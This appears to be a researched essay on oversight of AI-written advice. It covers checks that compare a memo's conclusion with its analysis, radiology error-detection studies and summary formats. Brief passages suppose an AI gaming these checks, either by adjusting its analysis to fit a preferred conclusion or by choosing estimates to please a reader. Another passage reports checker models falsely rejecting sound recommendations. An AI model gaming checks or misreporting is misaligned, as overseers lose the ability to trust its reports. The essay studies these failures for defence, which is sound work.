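Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The procedure gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826.

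That is better than either the people or the AI alone. If the people are only guessing, the same calculation gives 0.65, and it would be better to use the AI's answer alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. They simulated it by combining judgements that people had already made without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The advantage was largest for the weakest third of participants, at about 8 points, and was about 2 points for the strongest third.

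The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right, where the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people the advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate. People who receive advice tend to keep their own opinion. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong they kept their own 80% of the time. Second judges who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

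Advised people rejected 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 66% of its right ones, a d′ of about 0.43. The second judges rejected 47% and 29%, a d′ of about 0.48. These are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that when the two sides disagree, the procedure hardly helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Its main effect is that people accept the AI's answer more often, which improves accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, ordinary advice worked better, since people who received it rejected more of the wrong answers.

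The procedure suits work like reading scans, where trained people can judge each case themselves and there are two possible answers. A hospital could have junior doctors judge first and ask a senior doctor only when they disagree with the AI. Even then it takes more labour, because the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, so a hundred cases need about 133 human judgements, each made from scratch. When people were barely better than chance, as with detecting fake hotel reviews, the procedure did worse than some forms of advice with explanations.

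Most readers of written advice are in a worse position than those doctors. A minister asks for an assessment because she lacks the time and knowledge to make her own, and her unaided opinion on a foreign weapons programme might be little better than a guess. If she happened to agree with the AI, its answer would stand under the procedure without further checks. Many conclusions also aren't a choice between two options, so it would be hard to tell whether two independent answers agreed.

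In a more modest version, the reader checks for a mismatch by writing down what follows from the AI's analysis before she uncovers its conclusion. Berger and colleagues did not try this. She needs no independent knowledge of the subject, but she must read the whole analysis and reason about it correctly. An administrator who did not think to multiply the chances in the scanner memo might well write down "likely", find the same word in the memo's conclusion, and book the patients with more confidence than before.

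## Automatic checks that compare the conclusion with the analysis

A computer program can compare every report's conclusion with its analysis before an overseer sees the report. Hurried readers skip this comparison, and even careful readers often get it wrong. An entailment check tests whether the analysis supports each claim in the conclusion. In blind re-derivation, a second model draws its own conclusion from the analysis without seeing the original one. A numeric check recalculates the probabilities. Researchers have tested checks similar to the entailment check on more than 140,000 real medical reports. The other two are still proposals for written advice, though experiments on other tasks give some reason to expect them to work.

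### Testing each claim against the analysis

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment check on a piece of advice would go like this:

1. Split the bottom line into separate claims. "The drug is safe and lowers blood pressure in adults" makes at least two.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the analysis that bear on it.
3. Ask whether someone who accepted those passages would also have to accept the claim, and mark it as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
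4. Go through the analysis in the other direction and list any exception or dissent that the bottom line leaves out.
5. Show the overseer every problem with the relevant passage.

A published survey contains errors that such a check should catch. Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen (2024), in *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, asked 146 doctors at a Johannesburg hospital how they use reports on scans. The text says that 67.1% read only the comment at the end, but in the results table 67.1% disagreed with that statement and 19.9% agreed. The discussion section repeats the claim about "just over two-thirds" of doctors and offers badly structured reports as a possible reason. The abstract also says that 53.8% of radiologists preferred to report in paragraphs, but in the table 53.8% rejected paragraphs and 26.9% preferred them.

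An entailment check would mark both claims as contradicted, but it would not show whether the text or the table was wrong. The table is more believable on the first point, because 72% of the same doctors said they read the entire report.

It is hard to decide how strict a checker should be. Advice rarely follows from its evidence with logical certainty, so a checker that required this would flag nearly every memo. A lenient checker would accept "likely" for the hospital scanner, since each of the three conditions for delivery is likely and nothing in the memo contradicts that conclusion.

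### Hiding the conclusion from the checker

An entailment check gives the model both the analysis and the conclusion, so the conclusion may influence how it judges the analysis. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave open-weight models school maths problems with worked solutions and asked for the answers. In some solutions, every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, got 99% of the problems right when the last line was correct and none of 200 right when it was wrong. Mistral-7B fell from 100% to 2%.

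Garcia also tried the reverse, putting errors in the steps and leaving the last line correct. The even smaller Qwen 2.5-3B then answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 40% when the steps were right and the last line was wrong, so the last line influenced its answers much more than the reasoning did. A checker that worked this way would approve almost any memo, because it would repeat the memo's conclusion.

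Larger models were misled less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, gave the stated wrong answer 30% of the time, while Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion, did so only 1% of the time. The strongest current models are far larger, so hiding the conclusion from them may make little difference, at least for school maths. Garcia asked the models to answer the problems, and a model asked to look for a contradiction instead might be harder to mislead. But a company that checks every report may well choose a small, cheap model, and a memo's analysis is usually less clear-cut than a maths solution.

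Hiding the conclusion is a simple precaution:

1. Delete the bottom line and anything else that gives it away, such as the title, the summary and sentences that begin "We therefore recommend".
2. Give the rest to a second model with a neutral version of the question that the advice was meant to answer.
3. Ask for a conclusion, as a number if possible, and repeat this in several new conversations.
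4. Compare the answers with the original bottom line, and flag any difference that could change the decision.

For the scanner memo, the question would be "What is the chance that the scanner arrives by March?" rather than "Is delivery by March likely?" A model that multiplies the three chances, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, gets 34%. The program flags the memo because its bottom line describes delivery by March as "likely".

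A model that averages the chances instead of multiplying them answers 70%, agrees with the bottom line and lets the memo through. Repeating the question helps if the model makes this mistake occasionally, but not if it makes it every time. If each run is independent and has an 80% chance of multiplying correctly, at least three of five answers will be right about 94% of the time.

Blind re-derivation can also raise false alarms that the entailment check avoids, because two competent advisers can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, especially when they have to recommend something. If the analysis of two suppliers finds one cheaper and the other faster, a second model may choose a different supplier from the first, even though both choices fit the analysis. The method therefore suits forecasts and findings better than recommendations that depend on what the reader values.

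### Recalculating the probabilities

Ordinary software can do the arithmetic once a model has extracted the figures. A numeric check has five steps:

1. List each probability in the analysis and the event it refers to.
2. Record how the events combine, for example whether all of them must happen or any one is enough.
3. Calculate the overall chance.
4. Convert the word in the bottom line to a range, using a scale chosen in advance.
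5. Flag the report if the calculated chance falls outside the range.

In the scanner memo, all three events must happen, so the software multiplies the figures and gets 34%. On the US intelligence scale, "likely" means 55–80%, so the bottom line overstates the chance by at least 21 percentage points. The flag would still be correct if each figure were 0.1 too low, since the overall chance would be only about 50%.

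The check needs a third result besides "match" and "mismatch". If the analysis gives probabilities in words instead of figures, the overall chance could fall anywhere in a wide range, only part of which counts as "likely". The program should then report "undetermined" and request numbers, because an overseer might read "match" as confirmation that the analysis supports the conclusion.

Most of the risk is in the second step. Suppose the model misread the memo and recorded the three events as alternatives, any one of which would get the scanner delivered. The software would treat them as independent and calculate 1 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.976. It would flag the memo for understating the chance, and anyone who trusted the flag would become even surer of delivery by March. To guard against this, the program can display the structure it used ("all three needed") next to the result, so that an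 overseer can confirm the structure in a few seconds.

### What doctors read in a radiology report

The best evidence on these checks comes from radiology. A report on a scan has a detailed findings section, which closely resembles an analysis, and a short conclusion, usually called the impression. Other doctors act on the impression.

The share of doctors who read only the conclusion of a radiology report varies with the group surveyed. *Decoding collaboration obstacles* (Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 59 specialists (39%) at a centre in Zurich said they did. *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,253 physicians in France, and 17.4% said the same. Its abstract says 60.3% frequently read the whole report, but more than half of that group read the findings depending on what the conclusion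 says. Only 28.5% of all respondents said they read everything.

Reading the findings only when the conclusion seems to require it saves time, but fails when the conclusion is wrongly reassuring. If the findings describe a fracture and the conclusion reports none, a doctor with this habit has no reason to look further. The mistake can also spread, since 55.7% of the French physicians copy the radiologist's conclusion word for word into the patient's record. About 7% admitted to making a medical error because they had not read a report carefully enough.

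These doctors were describing their own habits and may have overstated how much they read. Only 7.4% of those invited to the French survey responded, and most respondents were under 35. Radiologists may be too pessimistic about their readers. In Johannesburg, 22 of 26 radiologists believed that clinicians look only at the closing comment, about four times the share of clinicians who said they do.

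### How often findings and impression disagree

Nobody has a good general figure for how often the two sections conflict. The largest count comes from *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists examined the text of 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, all of which a senior colleague had already routinely reviewed, and found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. That figure includes misused words and wrong units as well as conflicts between the findings and the impression.

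Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, classed 19.7% of the 1,170 errors in a Beijing hospital's log as discrepancies between findings and impression. If the same share of errors in the reports Wang and colleagues studied were of this kind, a little under 1% of those reports would contain such a discrepancy. This is only a rough guess, because it combines data from two hospitals that used different definitions.

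Summaries of research seem to do much worse. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (2017) covered 17 studies of biomedical papers. Across those studies, 4% to 78% of abstracts were inconsistent with the full paper, with a median of 39%. In the studies that reported major inconsistencies separately, the median for those was 19%. An abstract summarizes a whole paper, while an impression summarizes a page or less, so the inconsistency rate for AI memos may depend heavily on their length.

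### How well the radiology tools work

Several groups have tested models that look for errors inside a report's text. Wang and colleagues gave each report to Qwen3, an open-weight model, with a list of five kinds of error, including contradictions between the findings and the impression and items that appeared in only one of the two. Li and colleagues wrote a six-step prompt that has a model check a report in the order a radiologist would, with one step comparing the findings with the impression. *RadCLARE* (2025) describes a smaller language model trained on 1.4 million Chinese reports.

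Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, split error detection into stages. A cheap model first removed headers and other clutter, a stronger one listed possible errors, and a separate prompt re-examined each one. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted one error in each of 1,024 reports and asked the models, which had no special preparation, whether an error was present.

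| Test | Reports | Errors found | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95,582 real reports | 99% of the reports with errors | 10% |
| *RadCLARE* | 1,000 real reports | 86% | 12% |
| Li and colleagues, average of seven models | 1,200 real reports, chosen so that three-quarters had errors | 83% | 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,000 real reports | 14 errors; total unknown | 84% |
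| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 1,024 reports with planted errors | 66.5% | Not tested |

These results cover every kind of error the researchers looked for, and the models did less well on the kind closest to a mismatch between conclusion and analysis. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3 found 93% of the contradictions between findings and impression, but a quarter of its flags for them were wrong. GPT-4.1 found 71% to 89% of the planted inconsistencies in diagnosis, depending on the type of scan. Li and colleagues' six steps raised the score for detecting discrepancies between findings and impression from 0.69 to 0.81, on a scale that combines missed errors and false flags, where 1 is perfect.

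Wang and Kim both used real reports with few errors, but their results differed sharply. Kim's three-stage system flagged 88 of 1,000 reports, 14 of them correctly. Errors were rarer in Kim's sample, but that explains only part of the difference. The system wrongly flagged about 7.5% of sound reports, compared with roughly 0.5% for Qwen3. Even if 4.6% of Kim's reports had contained errors and the system had found them all, only about 39% of its flags would have been right.

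Different definitions probably explain much of the rest. Kim and colleagues counted a flag as wrong if it concerned a typing mistake or if reviewers could not confirm the error, while Wang and colleagues counted misspellings as errors. Many of the wrong flags in Kim and colleagues' test came from the model reading words too literally. For example, an earlier version of their system found a contradiction in a report that described the heart and great vessels as normal in its chest section and a compressed vein in its abdomen section. The re-examination stage removed that flag and cut the total number of wrong flags from 151 to 74 without losing any real errors.

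Tests on planted errors can also overstate how well a system works in practice. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o caught 88% of the errors that Salam, Stüwe and colleagues inserted for *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (2025). It also describes a tool for detecting left-right confusions that did much worse on real clinical reports than on an artificial set with a balanced mix of correct and faulty reports.

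Qwen3 also did better than three radiologists at this narrow task. On 300 reports that all contained errors, it identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while the radiologists managed 67%, 53% and 45%. It took about six seconds per report, compared with about a minute for the radiologists. They had only the text, without the scans they would normally have, and they lost credit for putting an error in the wrong category. Still, the result suggests that machines are well suited to the tedious work of checking whether two passages are consistent.

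### When a checker becomes too suspicious

A checker can also fail by rejecting sound advice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgements from five models that acted as overseers. Each model read a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a few candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the criteria, and when it broke one, an excerpt exposed the mistake.

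The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about its own checking. It gave no account, a four-step summary, an account of each criterion, or an account of each criterion plus a claim that it had rechecked one of them. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong.

The overseers caught between 99% and 100% of the wrong recommendations whatever the assistant wrote, but its account affected how they judged correct ones. Without labels showing which restaurant each excerpt described, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 60% of those with the most detailed account. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones stayed about the same, but their criterion for objecting shifted, as can happen with human overseers.

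The effect varied widely between models. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but by only 8 and 11 percentage points for two Claude Opus models. A company that tested a checker only on faulty reports would miss this difference, because all five models would look nearly perfect.

About 60% of the false rejections included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the excerpts eliminated that complaint and reduced false rejections in every model. But in the three non-Claude models, false rejections still rose as the assistant's account became more detailed. Some of these models treated a criterion as violated if no review confirmed it.

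Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the assistant's account before the overseer sees it, and using different models to check the account and to judge the recommendation. A program that compares a memo's conclusion with its analysis has to keep the analysis, but it can remove sentences such as "I verified each of these figures twice", which contain nothing to compare with the conclusion. It can also label each piece of evidence with the supplier, drug or delivery step it concerns.

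The study provides little evidence on whether confident claims can hide an error, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was plainly visible. It also used only 19 restaurant problems. Its evidence that some models reject sound work is more useful here, because the number of false alarms largely determines whether anyone will use a checker.

### How many flags are real

Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain a mismatch. The check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It produces 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the 135 flags are correct. Li and colleagues ran a simulation with slightly different assumptions, in which 5% of reports contained errors. They expected 123 flags per 1,000 reports, about 30% of them correct.

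An overseer who finds that seven in ten flags are wrong may conclude that the check is useless, even though it catches four in five mismatches. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption changed | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The check catches every mismatch | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The check wrongly flags 1% of sound reports | 40 | About 10 | 81% |
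| Only 10 reports in 1,000 have a mismatch | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Catching more mismatches barely changes the share of flags that are real, because there are so few to catch. Reducing false alarms changes it much more. The last row matters to any organisation whose reports are mostly good, because as its advisers improve, a larger share of the flags will be false even though the check works as well as before.

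Even if only 30% of flagged reports have a mismatch, reading those reports first makes an overseer's time far more productive. Suppose that reading an analysis takes three hours and that a reader notices three in ten mismatches. If 5% of all reports have a mismatch, someone who reads every report will spend about 200 hours for each mismatch they catch. Someone who reads only the flagged reports will spend about 33 hours, and less if the flag points to the right passages.

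The remaining 10 mismatches are among the 865 unflagged reports, so the chance that one of those reports contains a mismatch is about 1.2%, down from 5% before the check. That is low enough to skip reading the analysis for routine decisions, but someone should still read it when the decision is whether to board a foreign ship.

### How a flag should reach the overseer

People who receive too many false alarms tend to stop reading them, a problem hospital staff call alert fatigue. Kim and colleagues warn that alert fatigue could undermine their system, and cite research on how often clinicians override warnings about drug interactions. They consider 88 flags per 1,000 reports still too many for a busy department. However, neither they nor the other radiology groups measured how often doctors ignore flags about errors in reports, so the best way to present these flags is partly guesswork.

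Kim and colleagues' reviewers saw the report on the left of the screen and the suspected error, with the model's reason for flagging it, on the right. They could accept or reject it with one click. Li and colleagues likewise want each flag to appear with the passage it refers to, so that a radiologist can check it against the text. A flag on the scanner memo might read:

> **Conclusion:** "delivery by March is likely"
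>
> **Analysis:** chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three needed, which multiply to 34%
>
> **Severity:** high, because at 34% the hospital would probably not book patients for March

A flag should appear beside the bottom line, since a reader who stops there won't see a warning at the end. Quoting the conflicting passages from the conclusion and the analysis lets the overseer judge the flag in seconds without relying on the checker's explanation. People accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong, when it explains them. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study rated Qwen3's explanations 4.57 out of 5 on average, but a false flag can also come with a persuasive explanation.

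A severity rating could help overseers decide which flags to read first, though none of these radiology studies tested one. Wang and colleagues suggest an immediate alert for factual slips, such as confusing left and right, and a prompt for a radiologist to review problems of interpretation. For advice, the rating should depend on whether correcting the mismatch would change the decision, and shouldn't just repeat the checker's confidence. Qwen3-Next-80B's average reported confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

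Kim and colleagues propose running the check after a radiologist has dictated a report and before they sign it, with near-immediate alerts for emergencies and batches for outpatients. An AI system's memo could likewise go through the check before the overseer receives it. Having the system also rewrite its conclusion to match the analysis is risky, because the analysis may be the part that is wrong. When researchers tried such rewriting on general-knowledge questions, it replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected errors.

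In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) propose a more demanding process in which reviewers must finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, marks the differences, and supports each of the AI's points with an extract from the document. This should make it harder for reviewers simply to agree with the AI. But Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a single academic paper and did not test whether reviewers caught more errors. The process also requires someone to read the whole document, which busy overseers don't do.

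### What these checks cannot find

All three checks compare one part of a text with another, so they cannot detect an error that both parts share. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, neither the findings nor the impression will mention it, and the report will pass the checks. The report on the Chinese ship might have passed for the same reason.

These checks also miss anything the writer left out of the analysis, such as the fact that the haulier has no vehicles. Giving the checker the original documents would help, but it would then have to check the analysis against its sources, which is a larger and more expensive job.

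Training could make such omissions more common. If a developer rewards a model for writing reports that pass the check, the model could learn to draw conclusions that follow from its analysis, as intended, or to adjust the analysis to fit a conclusion it has already chosen. Raising the three estimates in the scanner memo to 0.9 each would give an overall chance of about 73% and satisfy every check described here. Someone would have to compare the estimates with the factory's, customs' and haulier's records to find the problem.

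The writer and the checker may also share a weakness. In Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 detected only 34% to 48% of physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would question. If a model wrote such a statement in both the findings and the impression, a similar model might well fail to flag it.

Choosing a checker from a different developer helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the writer fails to multiply the chances in 20% of memos like the one about the scanner. If the checker also fails to do so 20% of the time, but independently, both will be wrong on 4% of memos. If both models have learned the same mistake and always make it on the same memos, both will be wrong on 20%, and the checker will flag none of the faulty memos.

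## Summary formats that keep the evidence against a bad conclusion visible

When no automatic check flags a faulty memo, the overseer can catch the fault only by reading the memo, and a hurried overseer reads only the top. But whoever commissions the advice can usually choose its layout, so they can ask for a summary that includes enough of the analysis for a bad conclusion to look wrong.

### What a short summary needs

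Five items are worth the space, and each exposes one kind of mismatch particularly well. With them added, faulty conclusions about a merger, a supplier, a bridge, a school and a drug would look like this:

| Item in the summary | Mismatch it exposes | What the reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| A number or bounded range | Excess strength | "The two firms will merge (chance: 10–30%)" |
| The one or two steps the conclusion most depends on | Opposite direction | "Choose supplier B. Deciding factors: price and speed, where A did better" |
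| The strongest contrary evidence or dissent | Omitted dissent or exception | "The bridge can carry lorries. Against: not in hard frost" |
| What would change the conclusion | Conclusion that does not depend on the analysis | "Close the north school. Would change this: nothing identified" |
| A link to the passage behind each claim | Excess scope | "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults", linked to results for men under 50 |

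The pairing is loose. A number also exposes a conclusion that points the wrong way, as 34% does beside "likely" in the scanner memo.

If a summary doesn't give a probability, readers may infer the odds from how worried the experts seem. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a survey from October 2005, when bird flu was spreading. Most public health experts put the chance that the virus would start passing efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures, probably because they noticed the health experts' alarm and assumed the odds were high. The alarm was reasonable even at 10%, because the experts expected about 15% of infected people to die.

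US intelligence analysts must already attach a numbered citation to any judgement that depends on a source, according to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*. Such a citation leads to the original evidence, but to see that a conclusion doesn't match the analysis, readers need a link to the relevant passage of the analysis. When Kim and colleagues offered people links to sources, more than half never opened one. Many readers won't follow a link to the analysis either, so it is better to quote the passage if it is short.

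No experiment has tested these five items together. The writer who produced the faulty conclusion also fills them in, so an AI system that chose its estimates to please the administrator could complete all five without contradicting itself, and could present a weak objection as the strongest one. The items are more useful against carelessness, because a writer who has to put a number beside "likely" has another chance to notice that the two don't match.

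### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 760 grams broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared three reports, 28 slides in all, to help NASA judge the danger (Wadler 2013, *Professional Issues Assessment 3*). The slides reassured NASA's managers, but on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

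One of the slides had the title *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*. The engineers had used a computer model called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. They called the model conservative because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests. A bullet at the very bottom of the slide stated that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The line below it gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, about the size of a small suitcase, and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, a little bigger than a golf ball.

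The slide's title is broader than the tests justified. The tests supported "conservatism" for small pieces, and the slide's last line shows that they had little bearing on this one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte of Yale, an expert on presenting information. He counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences, with the 640-fold difference in size at the lowest level. (The investigators later put the difference at 400-fold.) The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times with several meanings, including damage severe enough to kill everyone on board. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more appropriate title.

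In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Tufte (2003) quotes a passage from the investigators' report that describes how more was lost as the analysis moved up the organisation. The engineers presented the Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who heard them thought it was rigorous. His summary of their 40-minute briefing omitted the uncertainties, and the senior managers who received it spent three minutes on the subject. A slide's title will probably survive that much shortening, but a doubt on its bottom line is unlikely to.

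A better slide title might not have saved the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that senior managers rushed their meetings towards a "preconceived bottom line" that the flight was safe. Managers had also refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. These managers could have dismissed a blunter slide too. And the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which has carbon panels instead of tiles, so even an excellent slide about tiles would have missed the most important question.

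Tufte blames PowerPoint for encouraging thin and fragmented reasoning. Several readers disagreed in comments on Tufte's web page. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, pointed out that the sentences would have been just as muddled in an ordinary document. David Glover, an advertising writer, drafted three plain bullet points that conveyed the danger, the last admitting that nobody knew how much damage the foam could cause. Glover's version supports the readers' argument, but it also describes the foam as 10 to 20 times larger than the test pieces, far below the figure on the original slide, and a clear layout can make a wrong number like this easier to believe. Another reader asked whether anyone had compared slides with other formats in a controlled experiment. Tufte offered comparisons from thousands of slides but no such experiment.

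### What existing formats place beside the conclusion

Several professions have formats that limit how far a conclusion can depart from its evidence. These formats differ in what they show the reader on the same page as the conclusion.

| Format | What appears near the conclusion | What can stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-first paragraph | Whatever reasons the writer picks | Figures, exceptions and dissent |
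| Key judgments with dissents beside them | Who disagrees, and why | Errors that everybody shares |
| Structured abstract | Methods and main results, under fixed headings | Contrary evidence, which has no heading of its own |
| Summary-of-findings table | The size of each effect and the quality of the evidence | The steps of an argument |

#### Dissents and alternatives

Directive 203, the source of the US probability scale, also covers some of the five items. According to ODNI, its standards require analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements, consider alternatives, argue clearly and logically, and point out significant differences in judgement. ODNI's list doesn't specify where in a report these should appear, so an analyst could meet the requirement to consider alternatives by discussing one only in an annex.

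Readers can miss a dissent that is far from the claim it disputes. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the State Department's objection to the uranium claim was some sixty pages away from it. But even a well-placed dissent can have little effect, as happened with the one about the aluminium tubes in President Bush's one-page summary. A dissent is harder to dismiss if readers are told who disagrees, why, and what qualifies them to judge. For example, "The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thinks the tubes are for rockets" gives readers more reason to doubt the conclusion than "some specialists disagree".

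With AI advice there may be nobody to dissent. The closest substitute is to run the system several times, or to use a second model, and report any conclusions that differ. A line such as "three of ten runs concluded that delivery by March is unlikely" would at least alert an administrator to a problem. Agreement among the runs would be much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

#### Structured abstracts

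Medical journals often divide abstracts into sections such as "Methods", "Results" and "Conclusions". This puts the main result a line or two above the claim it is meant to support, so a reader can compare them in a few seconds. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010), in *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, note that the format's inventors wanted to help people find and critically assess research.

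The headings don't prevent spin, and they suit some readers better than others. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Baki and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of how to summarise medical evidence. Clinicians asked for the academic layout, while policymakers asked writers to avoid it.

#### Summary-of-findings tables

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, puts a one-page table of findings near the front of many of its reviews. Each row covers one outcome, such as a blood clot, and gives the risk with and without the treatment and a rating of how good the evidence is. If a review concludes that a treatment "prevents clots", readers can see from the nearby table whether the benefit is tiny or the evidence is poor.

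Rosenbaum and colleagues tested the table in two small randomised trials. In the first, 72 people at a workshop on evidence-based medicine read a review with or without it. Of those with the table, 68% agreed that results for important outcomes were easy to find, compared with 40% of those without it. But in a discussion afterwards, many people gave a wrong answer when asked to work out the risk for treated patients. The table showed a difference, "9 fewer per 1,000", which they had to subtract from another figure. The researchers replaced the difference with the risk itself.

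The second trial tested how well 33 Cochrane staff understood a review of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots. Fifteen received the review with the new table and 18 received it without.

| | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk without stockings | 44% | 93% |
| Correct risk with stockings | 11% | 87% |
| Average time to find the risk without stockings | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

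These effects are large, even though the participants worked for the organisation that publishes the reviews and should have known how to find information in one. The table made no clear difference on two other questions, about the reviewers' confidence and which outcomes were important.

Other trials found less benefit. *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial at a workshop in Kenya that drew up national medical guidelines. Participants received reviews alone, reviews with a findings table, or "graded-entry" summaries, which have one page of main points, then a short narrative report, then the full review. According to Sharp and colleagues, neither the table nor the graded-entry format improved understanding, and the estimates slightly favored the reviews alone. The Kenyan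 participants had received the material a month before answering questions about it, while Rosenbaum's participants looked up their answers on the spot. A table may therefore help people look up a fact without helping them remember it.

Small changes to a table can also matter. Sharp and colleagues describe a trial with 284 people that compared the standard table with a redesigned one. The redesign raised the share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points on two of seven questions but hardly changed it on three others. In another trial, patients and doctors liked an infographic better than a plain-language summary but understood the evidence no better, so choosing a format by preference alone would not have improved understanding.

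None of these trials included a false conclusion for readers to catch. They show that a good table helps people find the right figure. Readers would need that figure to doubt a false conclusion, but they may still not compare the two.

### Separating the steps and adding alternatives

An AI system's analysis contains choices that a reader may not recognise as choices. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether a different layout makes these choices easier to see. They showed marketing and sales professionals an AI's answers to eight questions about a television company's sales, such as how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The answers explained in ordinary paragraphs what the AI had done. A highlighted note with every question warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the people who found the most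 flaws earned a bonus.

The first ten participants still missed many serious flaws. They were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions. For example, none of them objected when the AI looked for the best advertising budget only among amounts the company had spent before, although spending more was an obvious option.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and tested two new layouts. Half of the answers each person saw set out the AI's method in separate, headed steps. The other half also listed two alternatives under each step, such as another way of measuring a model's accuracy.

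The clearest result came from the pricing question, where the AI had tested only one price, $1,000, and drawn a conclusion about the whole range. Eight of nine people who saw separate steps noticed this, compared with five of ten who read paragraphs and four of nine who saw steps with alternatives. The extra text may have made a simple flaw harder to notice, and some participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. But on four other questions, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Seeing that the AI could have done something else may have made people think harder.

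With nine or ten people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The second survey also used new AI answers, and some of their flaws may have been easier to spot. Separating the steps takes almost no effort, so even this evidence is enough to justify it. The case for including alternatives is weaker, and they would probably work better if they were put in the reader's own terms. An administrator can judge "use another haulier" more easily than "use another forecasting method".

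### The scanner memo in three formats

The three summaries below are each 48 words long and begin with the same faulty conclusion. The first is a conclusion-first paragraph:

> Delivery by March is likely. The factory expects to finish the scanner on time, customs should then clear it, and a specialist haulier will probably have a vehicle free. Each step carries some risk of delay, but none looks serious. The hospital can start booking patients for March.

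An administrator who reads every word of this summary will find nothing wrong, because it leaves out the figures and its sentence about risk would be true of almost any delivery.

The next version separates the steps:

> Delivery by March is likely. It needs three things in turn:
>
> 1. The factory finishes on time (80%).
> 2. The scanner then clears customs (70%).
> 3. A specialist haulier then has a vehicle free (60%).
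>
> A delay at any step would mean missing March. The hospital can start booking patients now.

A reader can find the fault by multiplying the figures, but a hurried reader will probably see three percentages above 50 and move on.

The last version includes the five items:

> Delivery by March is likely.
>
> - Chance: 34% (range 21–50%)
> - Depends most on: finding a free haulier (60%), then customs (70%)
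> - Strongest evidence against: no haulier has confirmed a vehicle
> - Would change this: a guaranteed vehicle raises the chance to 56%
> - Based on: the delivery estimates in section 2

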